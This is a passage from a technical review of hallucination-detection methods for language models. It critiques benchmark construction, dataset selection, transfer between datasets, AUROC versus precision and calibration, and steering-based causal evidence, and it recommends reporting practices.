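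A second problem is that none of the 12 models in PARALLAX wrote the original answers in RAGTruth's question-answering data. Chen and colleagues list the models that did as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Hussain and Kantarcioglu rely on RAGTruth's expert labels, which apply only to those original answers. If Llama-3.3-70B read those answers, the probes measured its activations as it processed another model's text. If it wrote new answers, the expert labels don't apply to them. Either way, the experiment can't show whether a model's activations reveal its own hallucinations.

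The third problem is sample size. The researchers say they held out 20% of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 RAGTruth answers, about 31 of them hallucinated. With so few, the 95% interval for an AUROC near chance extends about 0.12 in each direction, so SAPLMA's 0.46 would be compatible with values from 0.34 to 0.58. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would differ significantly from chance in only about 36% of such tests, so "no better than chance" would be weak evidence that the signal is missing.

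The researchers may have scored more answers than this. Their interval for DRIFT on HaluBench, 0.889 to 0.938, is about as wide as 500 answers would give and less than half as wide as 100 would give. If they scored all 500 RAGTruth answers, the interval's half-width near chance would be about 0.055, and their best label-free method in the main discussion, which scored 0.571, would be significantly better than chance, although they say that no method was. They need to state how many answers they scored and whether they had used any of those answers to fit the probes.

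Detectors scored higher on RAGTruth in other studies. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached 0.871 on the original answers. For their benchmark OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had each tested model write its own answers to RAGTruth's prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. Their version of SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on four models. They also used different models, labels and classifiers from PARALLAX, so the gap can't be attributed only to who wrote the answers. But the near-chance scores in PARALLAX look more like a result of its set-up than a limit on what detectors can do.

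### What broader coverage shows

OpenHalDet is useful because it covers many kinds of task, while most detection papers test only a few. Eight of its 17 datasets are for question answering, ranging from multiple choice to conversation. The others cover document-based generation, summarisation, mathematics, theorem-based science, code, tool use and multilingual reading comprehension. Li and colleagues ran all the detectors on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested a 70-billion-parameter model on seven datasets.

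Results varied between tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 for tool use but 0.67 for summarisation and 0.61 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. A paper that tested SAPLMA only on tool use would make it look much better than one that tested it only on code.

Access to a model's internals did not guarantee a better detector. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors averaged 0.661 if they used only text, 0.665 if they also used probabilities, and 0.659 if they used internal states. The highest average on each of the four models, between 0.755 and 0.784, came from a probe on internal states, either SAPLMA or MIND, but perplexity, which required no training, averaged 0.732 on Llama-3.1-8B.

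The original version of MIND trains without human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu followed that approach and reported scores of 0.48 to 0.67 across their datasets. In OpenHalDet, where MIND ranks high, Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers because the original procedure was tied to its source data. The two papers therefore report results for different methods under the same name, and OpenHalDet's figures are not evidence that label-free detection works.

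The low scores in OpenHalDet are also hard to interpret. None of its more than 1,100 per-dataset AUROC values is below 0.5. Useless detectors should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so the researchers probably subtracted each such value from 1, turning 0.45 into 0.55. On a test set of 100 answers, a detector that guessed at random would then average about 0.55. An average of 0.57, such as the one for the contrast-based probe CCS on Llama-3.2-3B, may therefore mean very little. PARALLAX reports values below 0.5, so readers shouldn't compare the weakest detectors across the two studies.

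### What a good benchmark should contain

Chen and colleagues propose seven criteria for a detection benchmark:

- organic hallucinations
- test labels that people have verified
- tasks with long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the source and claims it doesn't support
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

They compared 23 existing benchmarks with this list, and none met every criterion. They regard the first two criteria as essential, and their experiments show why. One piece of evidence is the contrast between HaluEval and the organic datasets. Another comes from a judge whose prompt included a few worked examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against another LLM judge's labels and 0.692 against human labels. The higher score mostly measures how closely two similar judges agree.

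The other criteria depend more on the purpose of the test. In the researchers' own table, RAGTruth fails only because it has no deliberately imperfect training labels. Those are useful for studying how well training works with bad data, but they aren't needed to evaluate a finished detector. The list also omits two requirements that PARALLAX shows to be important. One is an artifact baseline. The other is that the tested model write the answers, which is necessary when a detector is supposed to find a model's own errors from its internal states.

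TRIVIA+ meets all seven criteria. It has 3,224 answers to questions from five older datasets, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful to the source document. The documents average 9,300 characters, about three times the average of the next longest document-based dataset in the comparison. But a few very long documents raise that average, and the median of 2,800 characters is slightly below the other dataset's median. Long documents were difficult for the detectors. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on those over 5,000.

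They were difficult for people too. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time in training, so the researchers collected up to six votes per answer.

The 35% rate does not estimate how often models hallucinate, because the researchers selected the dataset's questions to find more errors for the annotators. They kept only questions where a commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. As the Mistral examples showed, a low ROUGE score can just mean that an answer is long. The filter probably did not make detection much easier, since detection scores differed by no more than 0.05 in AUROC between answers with different amounts of overlap.

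A benchmark's questions also determine which kinds of error it contains. In PARALLAX, the detector based on activation variance scored 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where variance was lower on the wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the lower variance to the model confidently repeating popular myths. Reversing the score would give 0.73 on TruthfulQA, but a user would have to know in advance which kind of error to expect.

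### Transfer between datasets

A detector that works on many datasets may not transfer between them. Li and colleagues trained their supervised probes on labelled answers from each dataset, then tested them on other answers from the same dataset. In practice, people will use a probe on questions that its training data did not cover. Researchers can test for this by training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another. Chen and colleagues recommend such tests but leave them to future work.

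Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran them for DRIFT on Llama-3.3-70B. The rows below show where they trained the probe, and the columns show where they tested it.

| | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
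| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The 30 results for transfer to a different dataset average 0.50, which is chance, and some are well below it. The probe trained on RAGTruth gave correct answers in HaluBench higher suspicion scores than hallucinated ones in about 69% of comparisons, so using it on HaluBench would be worse than having no detector.

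The table doesn't support the researchers' claim that probes transfer well between datasets of the same type and fail between types. Their example of successful transfer, from HaluEval to HaluBench, goes from a dataset with answers in the prompt to one without, while transfer from RAGTruth to HaluBench stays within one type and fails badly. The HaluEval probe also did better on HaluBench than on HaluEval itself, which might mean the two datasets share material or a shortcut.

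These results may understate how well DRIFT transfers, because the transfer experiment seems to have used a weaker version of the probe. When DRIFT is trained and tested on HaluEval, it scores 0.640 in that experiment and 0.96 in the main results. For HaluBench, the scores are 0.804 and 0.915. The experiment also tested only one method on one model, so it justifies testing each detector for transfer but not assuming that all of them will fail.

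### Choosing datasets after seeing the results

Suppose a new detector is exactly as good as its rival, and its developers test both on ten datasets. Which one comes out ahead on each dataset is then a coin toss. If the developers publish only the new detector's three best results, they have a 94.5% chance of being able to report three wins out of three, because it needs to win on only three of the ten datasets. If they had chosen three datasets in advance, the chance would have been 12.5%.

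The three best of ten results may show a substantial lead by chance alone. If two methods perform equally well, but the difference in their AUROC on each dataset varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the three best results will show an average lead of about 0.03.

In Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA wins on eight datasets and MIND on nine, so an author could make either method look much better by choosing which datasets to report.

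| Datasets included | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K | 0.835 | 0.651 |
| MBPP, Belebele, RAGTruth | 0.645 | 0.724 |
| All 17 | 0.757 | 0.742 |
| All except HotpotQA | 0.745 | 0.752 |

Averaging over all 17 datasets is fairer, but the last row shows that one dataset can decide the ranking. On HotpotQA, SAPLMA scored 0.953 and MIND 0.578. This model's HotpotQA scores move in steps of 1/64, which is consistent with a test set that has only 64 pairs of hallucinated and correct answers, for example 2 hallucinated and 32 correct. If so, a few answers that could easily have gone the other way would determine which detector has the higher average.

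Researchers can choose from many benchmarks, and a list that Li and colleagues compiled from the original detector papers shows how their choices differ. HaloScope uses TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP, while ICR Probe uses HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. SAPLMA mainly uses true and false statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. The first two papers share only TriviaQA, and neither shares a dataset with SAPLMA. These differences don't show that anyone hid unfavourable results, since researchers may choose a dataset because it suits their method or because an earlier paper used it. But readers can't tell whether unfavourable results were left out unless each paper reports what else was tried.

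### What to report about benchmarks

Authors should explain why they chose each dataset and whether they chose it before or after seeing any results on it. They should also list the datasets they tried and dropped, with their reasons and any scores. A dated plan written before the experiments makes the explanation easier to believe. If they added a dataset later because a reviewer asked for it or because the first results were unclear, they can say so and mark those results as exploratory.

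For each dataset, researchers have to report where both the correct and the hallucinated answers came from, including whether anyone told a model to make mistakes. They should also state whether the tested model wrote the answers or read answers from another source, and exactly what text was in its prompt. Naming the dataset is not enough, because studies can use the same dataset differently. For example, Li and colleagues used HaluEval's questions but had the tested models answer them, so their scores are not comparable with scores on the original answers.

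The description should also say which answers were excluded. When Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, a detector that analyses a model's attention, it couldn't process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the documents were too long. A score on the remaining answers leaves out some of the hardest cases.

A public benchmark may also be contaminated, meaning that a model saw its questions and answers in training. Memorised answers would lower the model's hallucination rate, and a detector might learn to separate memorised questions from unfamiliar ones. All five sources of TRIVIA+ date from 2016 to 2020, before any of the models that answered its questions. If the training data is public, authors can search it for the benchmark. Otherwise, they can compare results with those on similar questions written after the training cutoff. They should at least give the benchmark's date and the model's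 training cutoff, and say what they could not check.

Each dataset needs at least one artifact baseline, with a formula or code for scoring a single answer. A classifier given only the answer's text, plus the length baseline, would catch many shortcuts. If the detector needs training, the baseline should be trained on the same examples.

Finally, authors should publish the result for every dataset and model, with a confidence interval and the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in the test set. Averages can accompany these results but not replace them. Full tables also let readers find errors. In the OpenHalDet results, HaloScope's percentage scores for two Llama models are identical to two decimal places on 9 of the 17 datasets, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. HaloScope's averages for the two models also match, at 61.39%, but only the full table shows which results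 are affected.

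## What does a detection score show?

Even with accurate labels and a benchmark free of shortcuts, an AUROC leaves out the threshold, the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake is. Users need all three to judge how many of a detector's warnings will be right and whether the warnings are worth having.

### From a ranking to a warning

Suppose a detector runs at a threshold where its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so it flags 80% of hallucinated answers and passes 80% of correct ones. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.88, slightly above the usual range for factual questions. Its precision is

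precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Base rate | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives a common reason for choosing AUROC, its robustness to class imbalance. That robustness helps when comparing detectors across datasets, but it also means that AUROC doesn't show that precision drops sharply where hallucinations are rare.

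The base rate also affects whether a detector is worth running. At a base rate of 5%, this detector catches 40 hallucinations and raises 190 false alarms, so it is worth running only if a missed hallucination does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 50%, it is worth running if a miss does at least a quarter as much harm as a false alarm.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can suit different users. Suppose detector A scores 60% of hallucinated answers above every correct answer, but doesn't separate the other 40% from correct ones. Detector B scores 60% of correct answers below every hallucinated answer, but doesn't separate the other 40% from hallucinated ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, A's precision at 60% recall is 100% and B's is 12%. At 90% recall, A's precision falls to 6% and B's is still 12%. A is better for someone who will act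 only on near-certain errors, and B is better for someone who has to catch almost all of them.

Detection thresholds don't transfer well between datasets with different hallucination rates. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models hallucinated on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, 74% from Natural Questions and 2.5% from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Even the 0.82 is lower than the 0.85 that flagging every answer would have given.

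### The highest AUROC and the lowest precision

The detection tables in *Readable but Not Controllable* show how far AUROC and precision can diverge. The paper tests logistic regression probes on about 21,000 answers from each of four models. Each probe uses the activations of one layer, taken at about the point where the answer begins.

| Model | Base rate | AUROC | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 90% recall |
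|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.8% | 0.863 | 58% | 41% |
| BioMistral-7B | 44.6% | 0.808 | 72% | 64% |
| Meditron-7B | 55.7% | 0.796 | 76% | 74% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.767 | 76% | 74% |

Llama-3.1 has the highest AUROC and the lowest precision. Flagging every one of its answers would give a precision of 21%, and its probe roughly doubles that even at 90% recall. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, which the paper says "perform best" on precision, hallucinate so often that flagging every answer would already give a precision of 56% or 57%.

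At 90% recall, the Llama-3.1 probe flags 33% of correct answers and the other three flag 40% to 43%, as calculated from the base rates and precisions. If Llama-3.1 hallucinated as often as PMC-LLaMA and its probe kept the same error rates, the probe's precision would be 78%, the highest of the four. The Llama-3.1 probe is the best at separating hallucinated from correct answers, but at the model's actual hallucination rate, most of the probe's warnings at this setting are false.

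### How pooling datasets can raise AUROC

Each AUROC in that table is computed on answers pooled from four datasets. Pooling can make a detector look better than it is on any one of them. Suppose two datasets have 100 answers each, with 90 hallucinated in the first and 10 in the second. A detector gives every answer in the first dataset a higher score than every answer in the second, but can't separate hallucinated answers from correct ones within either. Its AUROC is 0.50 on each dataset and 0.90 on the two together.

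Something similar probably explains much of the PMC-LLaMA result. Two of the datasets, MedMCQA and MedQA, contain medical exam questions, on which PMC-LLaMA hallucinates 71% and 75% of the time. The others are parts of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The model hallucinates 44% of the time on the expert-labelled part and 7% of the time on the automatically generated part. In three quarters of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC, the hallucinated answer and the correct answer therefore come from different datasets.

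The pooled AUROC is 0.767, but probes trained and tested on one dataset at a time scored 0.600 on MedMCQA, 0.586 on MedQA, 0.778 on the automatic part of PubMedQA and 0.719 on the expert part. The paper doesn't give the layer and token position for those four scores, so they may differ from those used for the 0.767. Another table in the paper reports pooled and separate scores at the same token position, so those can be compared directly. The first column of figures below, calculated for this report from the paper's counts, shows the AUROC of a score based only on which dataset a question came from.

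| Model | Dataset only | Pooled | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.746 | 0.632 |
| Meditron | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.920 | 0.804 |
| BioMistral | 0.719 | 0.784 | 0.707 | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.771 |

For PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question comes from is almost as useful for detecting hallucinations as the probe. Flagging every exam question and nothing else would catch 94% of the model's hallucinations with 73.5% precision, while the probe has 73.8% precision at 90% recall.

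This is still an inference, because the separate probes had less training data than the pooled one (only 847 answers in the smallest dataset), which could also have lowered their scores. Settling the question would require scoring the pooled probe within each dataset. The Llama-3.1 results give much less reason for doubt, since the separate scores are close to or above the pooled score.

*HalluScan* has a smaller but cleaner example. One of its detectors, which needs no training, measures agreement between five sampled answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.932 on ARC-Challenge. Only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinated, all from one model, SmolLM2. On that model's answers alone, the AUROC was 0.778, and adding 150 correct answers from three other models raised it to 0.932. Cherif warns readers about the small number of hallucinated answers, but the paper's 95% interval, 0.883 to 0.976,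 excludes 0.778.

A pooled score can suit a service whose users ask the same mixture of questions as the test set. But if most of the score comes from recognising exam questions, a simple question classifier would do the same job without access to the model's activations.

### Transfer in the medical study

*Readable but Not Controllable* also tested every probe on the datasets it wasn't trained on. The table shows the AUROCs for the weakest and strongest of the four models.

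| Model | Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA | MedMCQA | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.548 | 0.537 |
| PMC-LLaMA | MedQA | 0.466 | 0.586 | 0.413 | 0.452 |
| PMC-LLaMA | PubMedQA, automatic | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.778 | 0.564 |
| PMC-LLaMA | PubMedQA, expert | 0.503 | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1 | MedMCQA | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.630 |
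| Llama-3.1 | MedQA | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1 | PubMedQA, automatic | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.974 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1 | PubMedQA, expert | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.903 | 0.834 |

For PMC-LLaMA, probes average 0.671 when tested on their own dataset but 0.504, about chance, across the 12 transfers to another dataset. The average also falls for the other models, from 0.746 to 0.567 for Meditron, from 0.801 to 0.601 for BioMistral, and from 0.863 to 0.688 for Llama-3.1.

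Llama-3.1's results are better than the near-chance transfer in PARALLAX. Its probes transfer well between the two sets of exam questions, but those trained on PubMedQA score below 0.60 on both exams. All four datasets are medical, so even the best model's results here don't support calling a probe a general detector of medical hallucination. The abstract's claim that a simple probe can "reliably detect" hallucination, with AUROC scores between 0.77 and 0.86, is true for this mixture of questions when the training data includes examples from each dataset.

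### Baselines that rank answers backwards

The same paper compares its probes with simpler methods, including two that use only the model's output probabilities. On PMC-LLaMA, a score based on low token probability has an AUROC of 0.266, and one based on token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) has 0.263. Both look much worse than the probe, which has an AUROC of 0.767.

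An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the score ranks answers backwards. Reversing the score's sign turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so the baselines would reach 0.734 and 0.737. The probe's lead over token entropy would shrink from 0.50 to 0.03. The reversed baselines would also slightly outperform SAPLMA, a trained probe that scored 0.731 in the comparison.

The comparison favours the probe because logistic regression learns from labelled examples whether a higher value of each activation indicates hallucination or its absence. The method for ranking neurons also allows either direction, since it takes the larger of each neuron's AUROC and 1 minus that AUROC. The output-probability baselines were scored only in the direction the researchers expected. These baselines matter because output confidence beat the probes on the larger models tested by Roy and colleagues.

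Reversing a detection score is legitimate if researchers choose the direction on labelled training data and keep it for the test. Choosing it after seeing the test results makes useless detectors look slightly useful, as probably happened in OpenHalDet. A method that needs labels to find its direction is also no longer label-free.

A reversed baseline may not detect hallucination either. Reversing the token-probability score treats PMC-LLaMA's more confident answers as more suspect, which would be odd as a general rule. Pooling may again explain the result. If the model is less confident on the automatic part of PubMedQA, where it rarely hallucinates, a reversed confidence score would mainly identify which dataset an answer came from. The baselines' scores within each dataset would show whether that happened.

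Cherif reversed three of the six scores in *HalluScan* because they ranked answers backwards, and reports no separate data for choosing the direction. One of the three, which compares answers with retrieved documents, had an AUROC of 0.454 over all 600 answers after reversal. The original direction must have given 0.546, so reversal made the score worse overall. On TruthfulQA alone, reversal raised its AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62. No single direction worked everywhere, which is a stronger reason for caution than a score that is always backwards. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a related problem with statistics computed from a model's internals, whose AUROC fell far below chance for one type of hallucination.

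### Precision-recall area

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the detector's average precision across thresholds that catch anywhere from a few hallucinations to all of them. Janiak and colleagues report it beside AUROC because hallucinated answers are often the minority. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it more informative than AUROC when few tokens are hallucinated.

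In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage. In their test set for SmolLM2, only 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) were such onsets. A simple neural network reached a high AUROC, 0.900, but a precision-recall area of only 0.330. It found about 103 onsets (39% recall) and raised about 220 false alarms (32% precision). A more elaborate classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.895, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.362. The classifiers rank differently on the two measures, although both gaps are small and come from a single training run.

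The area under a precision-recall curve must be compared with the base rate, because flagging at random gives an area equal to the base rate. An area of 0.330 is good when the base rate is 0.024, since it is nearly 14 times the random value. A much higher area can be worse than random flagging if the base rate exceeds it.

Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested nine detectors on answers to 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. The answers came from five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. On MedGemma-4B, the detector RadFlag had an AUROC of 37% and a precision-recall area of 73%. The model hallucinated on 76.5% of questions, so random flagging would have had a larger precision-recall area. On Lingshu-32B, a detector based on token entropy had a smaller area, 62%, but this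 was above the model's base rate of 44.1%, and the AUROC was 75%. Lawal and colleagues rightly say that these areas are comparable only between detectors on the same model.

They are less careful about thresholds. They suggest running their best detector, ReXTrust, at 80% recall and expect acceptable precision, but don't measure it. ReXTrust's lowest AUROC was 79.9%, on a model that hallucinated on 74% of questions. If its scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, precision at 80% recall would be about 86% at that base rate and about 10% at a base rate of 5%. The detector's usefulness to clinicians therefore depends heavily on how often the model in their clinic hallucinates.

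### Calibration and discrimination

A model or detector can also give each answer a probability of being correct. These probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.9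 to a wrong answer and 0.99 to a right one.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If 60% of answers are correct, a detector that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, the best possible value.

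The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), rewards both properties. It is 0.24 for the constant confidence of 0.6. Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time, but gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them, and gives the other half 0.3 and is right on 30%. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15, and its AUROC is 0.81. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports all three measures.

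Confidence scores with similar calibration error can differ in how well they separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining a model's confidence and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.036 and 0.043, with no significant difference between the best and the worst. But resolution, which measures this separation, was more than twice as high for agreement between the model's answers as for its stated confidence.

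A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a detector can tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. In *HalluScan*, about 56.5% of the answers were hallucinated, so assigning a probability of 0.565 to every answer would have given an ECE of zero. Semantic entropy had the best ECE of the six detectors, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own answers, had an ECE of 0.390 and an AUROC of 0.688. Cherif suggests that semantic entropy's probabilities may be more useful than self-evaluation's for weighing risks. That seems wrong, because a developer with some labelled data can rescale self-evaluation's scores to improve their calibration without changing their order, while rescaling can't improve semantic entropy's ranking.

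A probe can also be well calibrated because it identifies which dataset an answer comes from. PMC-LLaMA's probe has the lowest ECE of the four medical probes, 0.020, but also the lowest AUROC. Its Brier score of 0.171 is slightly worse than the 0.168 obtained by predicting each dataset's average hallucination rate for every answer in it. A low overall ECE can also hide large errors on some types of items. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 on all its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on those about dates and times, though part of the gap is due to ECE's tendency to be too high in small groups.

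For abstention, discrimination matters more than calibration. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 has to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The share of correct answers discarded falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

### What to report about detection scores

Alongside AUROC, authors should give the base rate and the precision at several stated recalls, such as 50%, 80% and 90%. They should also give the share of correct answers flagged at each recall, so that readers can estimate precision at their own base rate. If the paper proposes a use for the detector, the authors can make this estimate for a plausible range of base rates. Authors who report the area under the precision-recall curve should give the base rate with it.

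If authors train a probe on several datasets combined, they should score that same probe on each dataset separately, and compare its pooled score with that of a baseline that uses only which dataset each example came from. The same applies when they pool answers from several models.

Reports should state what their confidence intervals cover. For PMC-LLaMA, the 95% interval around the pooled AUROC is 0.760 to 0.774. It is narrow because the study has over 20,000 answers, but it applies only to new answers from the same mixture of four datasets and can't be used to predict performance on a fifth dataset.

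Researchers comparing two detectors should use a paired test, which evaluates both on the same answers. Some answers are hard for every detector, and pairing removes that shared variation. Lawal and colleagues used a paired permutation test and found ReXTrust significantly better than its strongest rival on all five models. However, they treated each question as a separate unit, although every image had 12 questions. Answers about the same image are likely to be wrong together, so permuting whole images would be safer. The gaps range from 9.5 to 33.5 percentage points, and most would probably remain significant.

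Baselines should get the same labelled data and tuning effort as the new method. ReXTrust learned from up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, while the other eight detectors had no training on this dataset. Lawal and colleagues attribute ReXTrust's advantage to its access to the model's hidden states, but some of it may come from the labels. A classifier trained on token probabilities from the same answers would help separate the two effects. Authors should also state how they decided whether a high or low score from each baseline indicates hallucination.

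Papers also need to explain how they chose the probe's layer. *Readable but Not Controllable* fits a probe at every layer and reports the best one. This inflates the score little with 20,000 answers, but can inflate it a lot on a small test set. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, the best of 32 useless, independent probes would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average, when chance is 0.5. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but readers can't tell by how much.

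Authors should choose layers, thresholds and other settings on data not used in the final test. For example, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* fits its methods on about 60,000 questions per dataset, chooses settings on another 2,000 and reports results on a further 2,000. A threshold chosen for 80% recall on the separate data might catch only 74% of hallucinations in the test set. Authors should report the 74%, because a user who sets a threshold in advance can't be sure of reaching the target recall either.

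## What evidence shows that an internal signal causes hallucination?

A probe can detect errors from a pattern that has no effect on the model's answers. Researchers fit the probe by searching for any combination of activations that separates hallucinated answers from correct ones, and the model's later layers may not use that combination.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a probe that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google chat model. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of Norlandia, which doesn't exist, and was about to write "Nor", the start of the country's name. Removing the component along one of the paper's detection directions hardly changed the probability of "Nor". This tested only the last step from activations to the next token, so the model might still use the signal earlier, but the probe's perfect score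 isn't evidence that it does.

A good probe doesn't single out one place in the network either, because errors leave traces throughout the network and a probe can pick up any of them. In the same study, two detection directions built by different methods were both almost perfect detectors but nearly perpendicular to each other. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, 500 randomly chosen neurons from one layer of BioMistral-7B gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the paper's best probe.

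### Levels of causal evidence

Researchers test a causal claim by changing the signal, and the evidence gets stronger as the experiment passes more of these tests:

1. **Behaviour.** Changing the signal changes the model's answers.
2. **Random comparison.** The change is larger than the one produced by random interventions of equal size.
3. **Specificity.** The intervention affects hallucination in particular, and doesn't just make the model refuse more, agree more or write worse text.
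4. **New data.** The effect holds on questions that played no part in choosing the direction, the layer or the strength, and preferably on other datasets and models.
5. **Natural errors.** The signal accounts for hallucinations that the model produces without any intervention.

The last test is the hardest. Suppose tripling a feature's strength makes a model hallucinate on 30 more questions out of 100, but suppressing the feature removes only 2 of the model's 20 ordinary hallucinations. The feature can cause hallucination, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the hallucinations users see.

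### Did the answers change?

Some papers call experiments "causal" even though they don't measure the model's answers. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) moved the hidden states of factual answers along a vector towards the average state of hallucinated ones. A classifier trained to separate the two groups then gave the moved states a higher probability of hallucination. This result was almost guaranteed, because the states had moved towards the group the classifier was trained to recognise. The researchers also tested random and perpendicular directions, but neither points towards the hallucinated group, so these controls don't help. According to their appendix, they injected the vector while the model was generating text. If so, they could have labelled the resulting answers and reported how many were false.

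Roy and colleagues tested the effect of steering on answers, and it corrected no hallucinated answer in any of their 42 combinations of model and strength. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. They added this difference at the layer where the probe worked best, just before the answer begins, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in each direction. Steering also corrected no hallucinated answers when they applied it to the final layer instead, or when they sampled answers instead of always taking the most probable token.

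The signal they steered was a fairly weak detector, as their AUROC figures show:

| Model | Accuracy | Best probe | Output confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
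| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Output confidence beat the probe on five of the seven models, although the paper twice gives the number as six. The abstract also gives the gap for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157, while the table, which is the better source, gives 0.101. Comparing confidence with the probe's score four tokens into the answer (0.604) instead of its best score (0.660) produces the larger figure, so it may have come from there.

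Qwen2.5-7B got roughly 180 of the 500 questions wrong. If steering corrected none of these errors, its true correction rate at those settings is probably below 2%, which is too low to be useful for correcting that model's answers.

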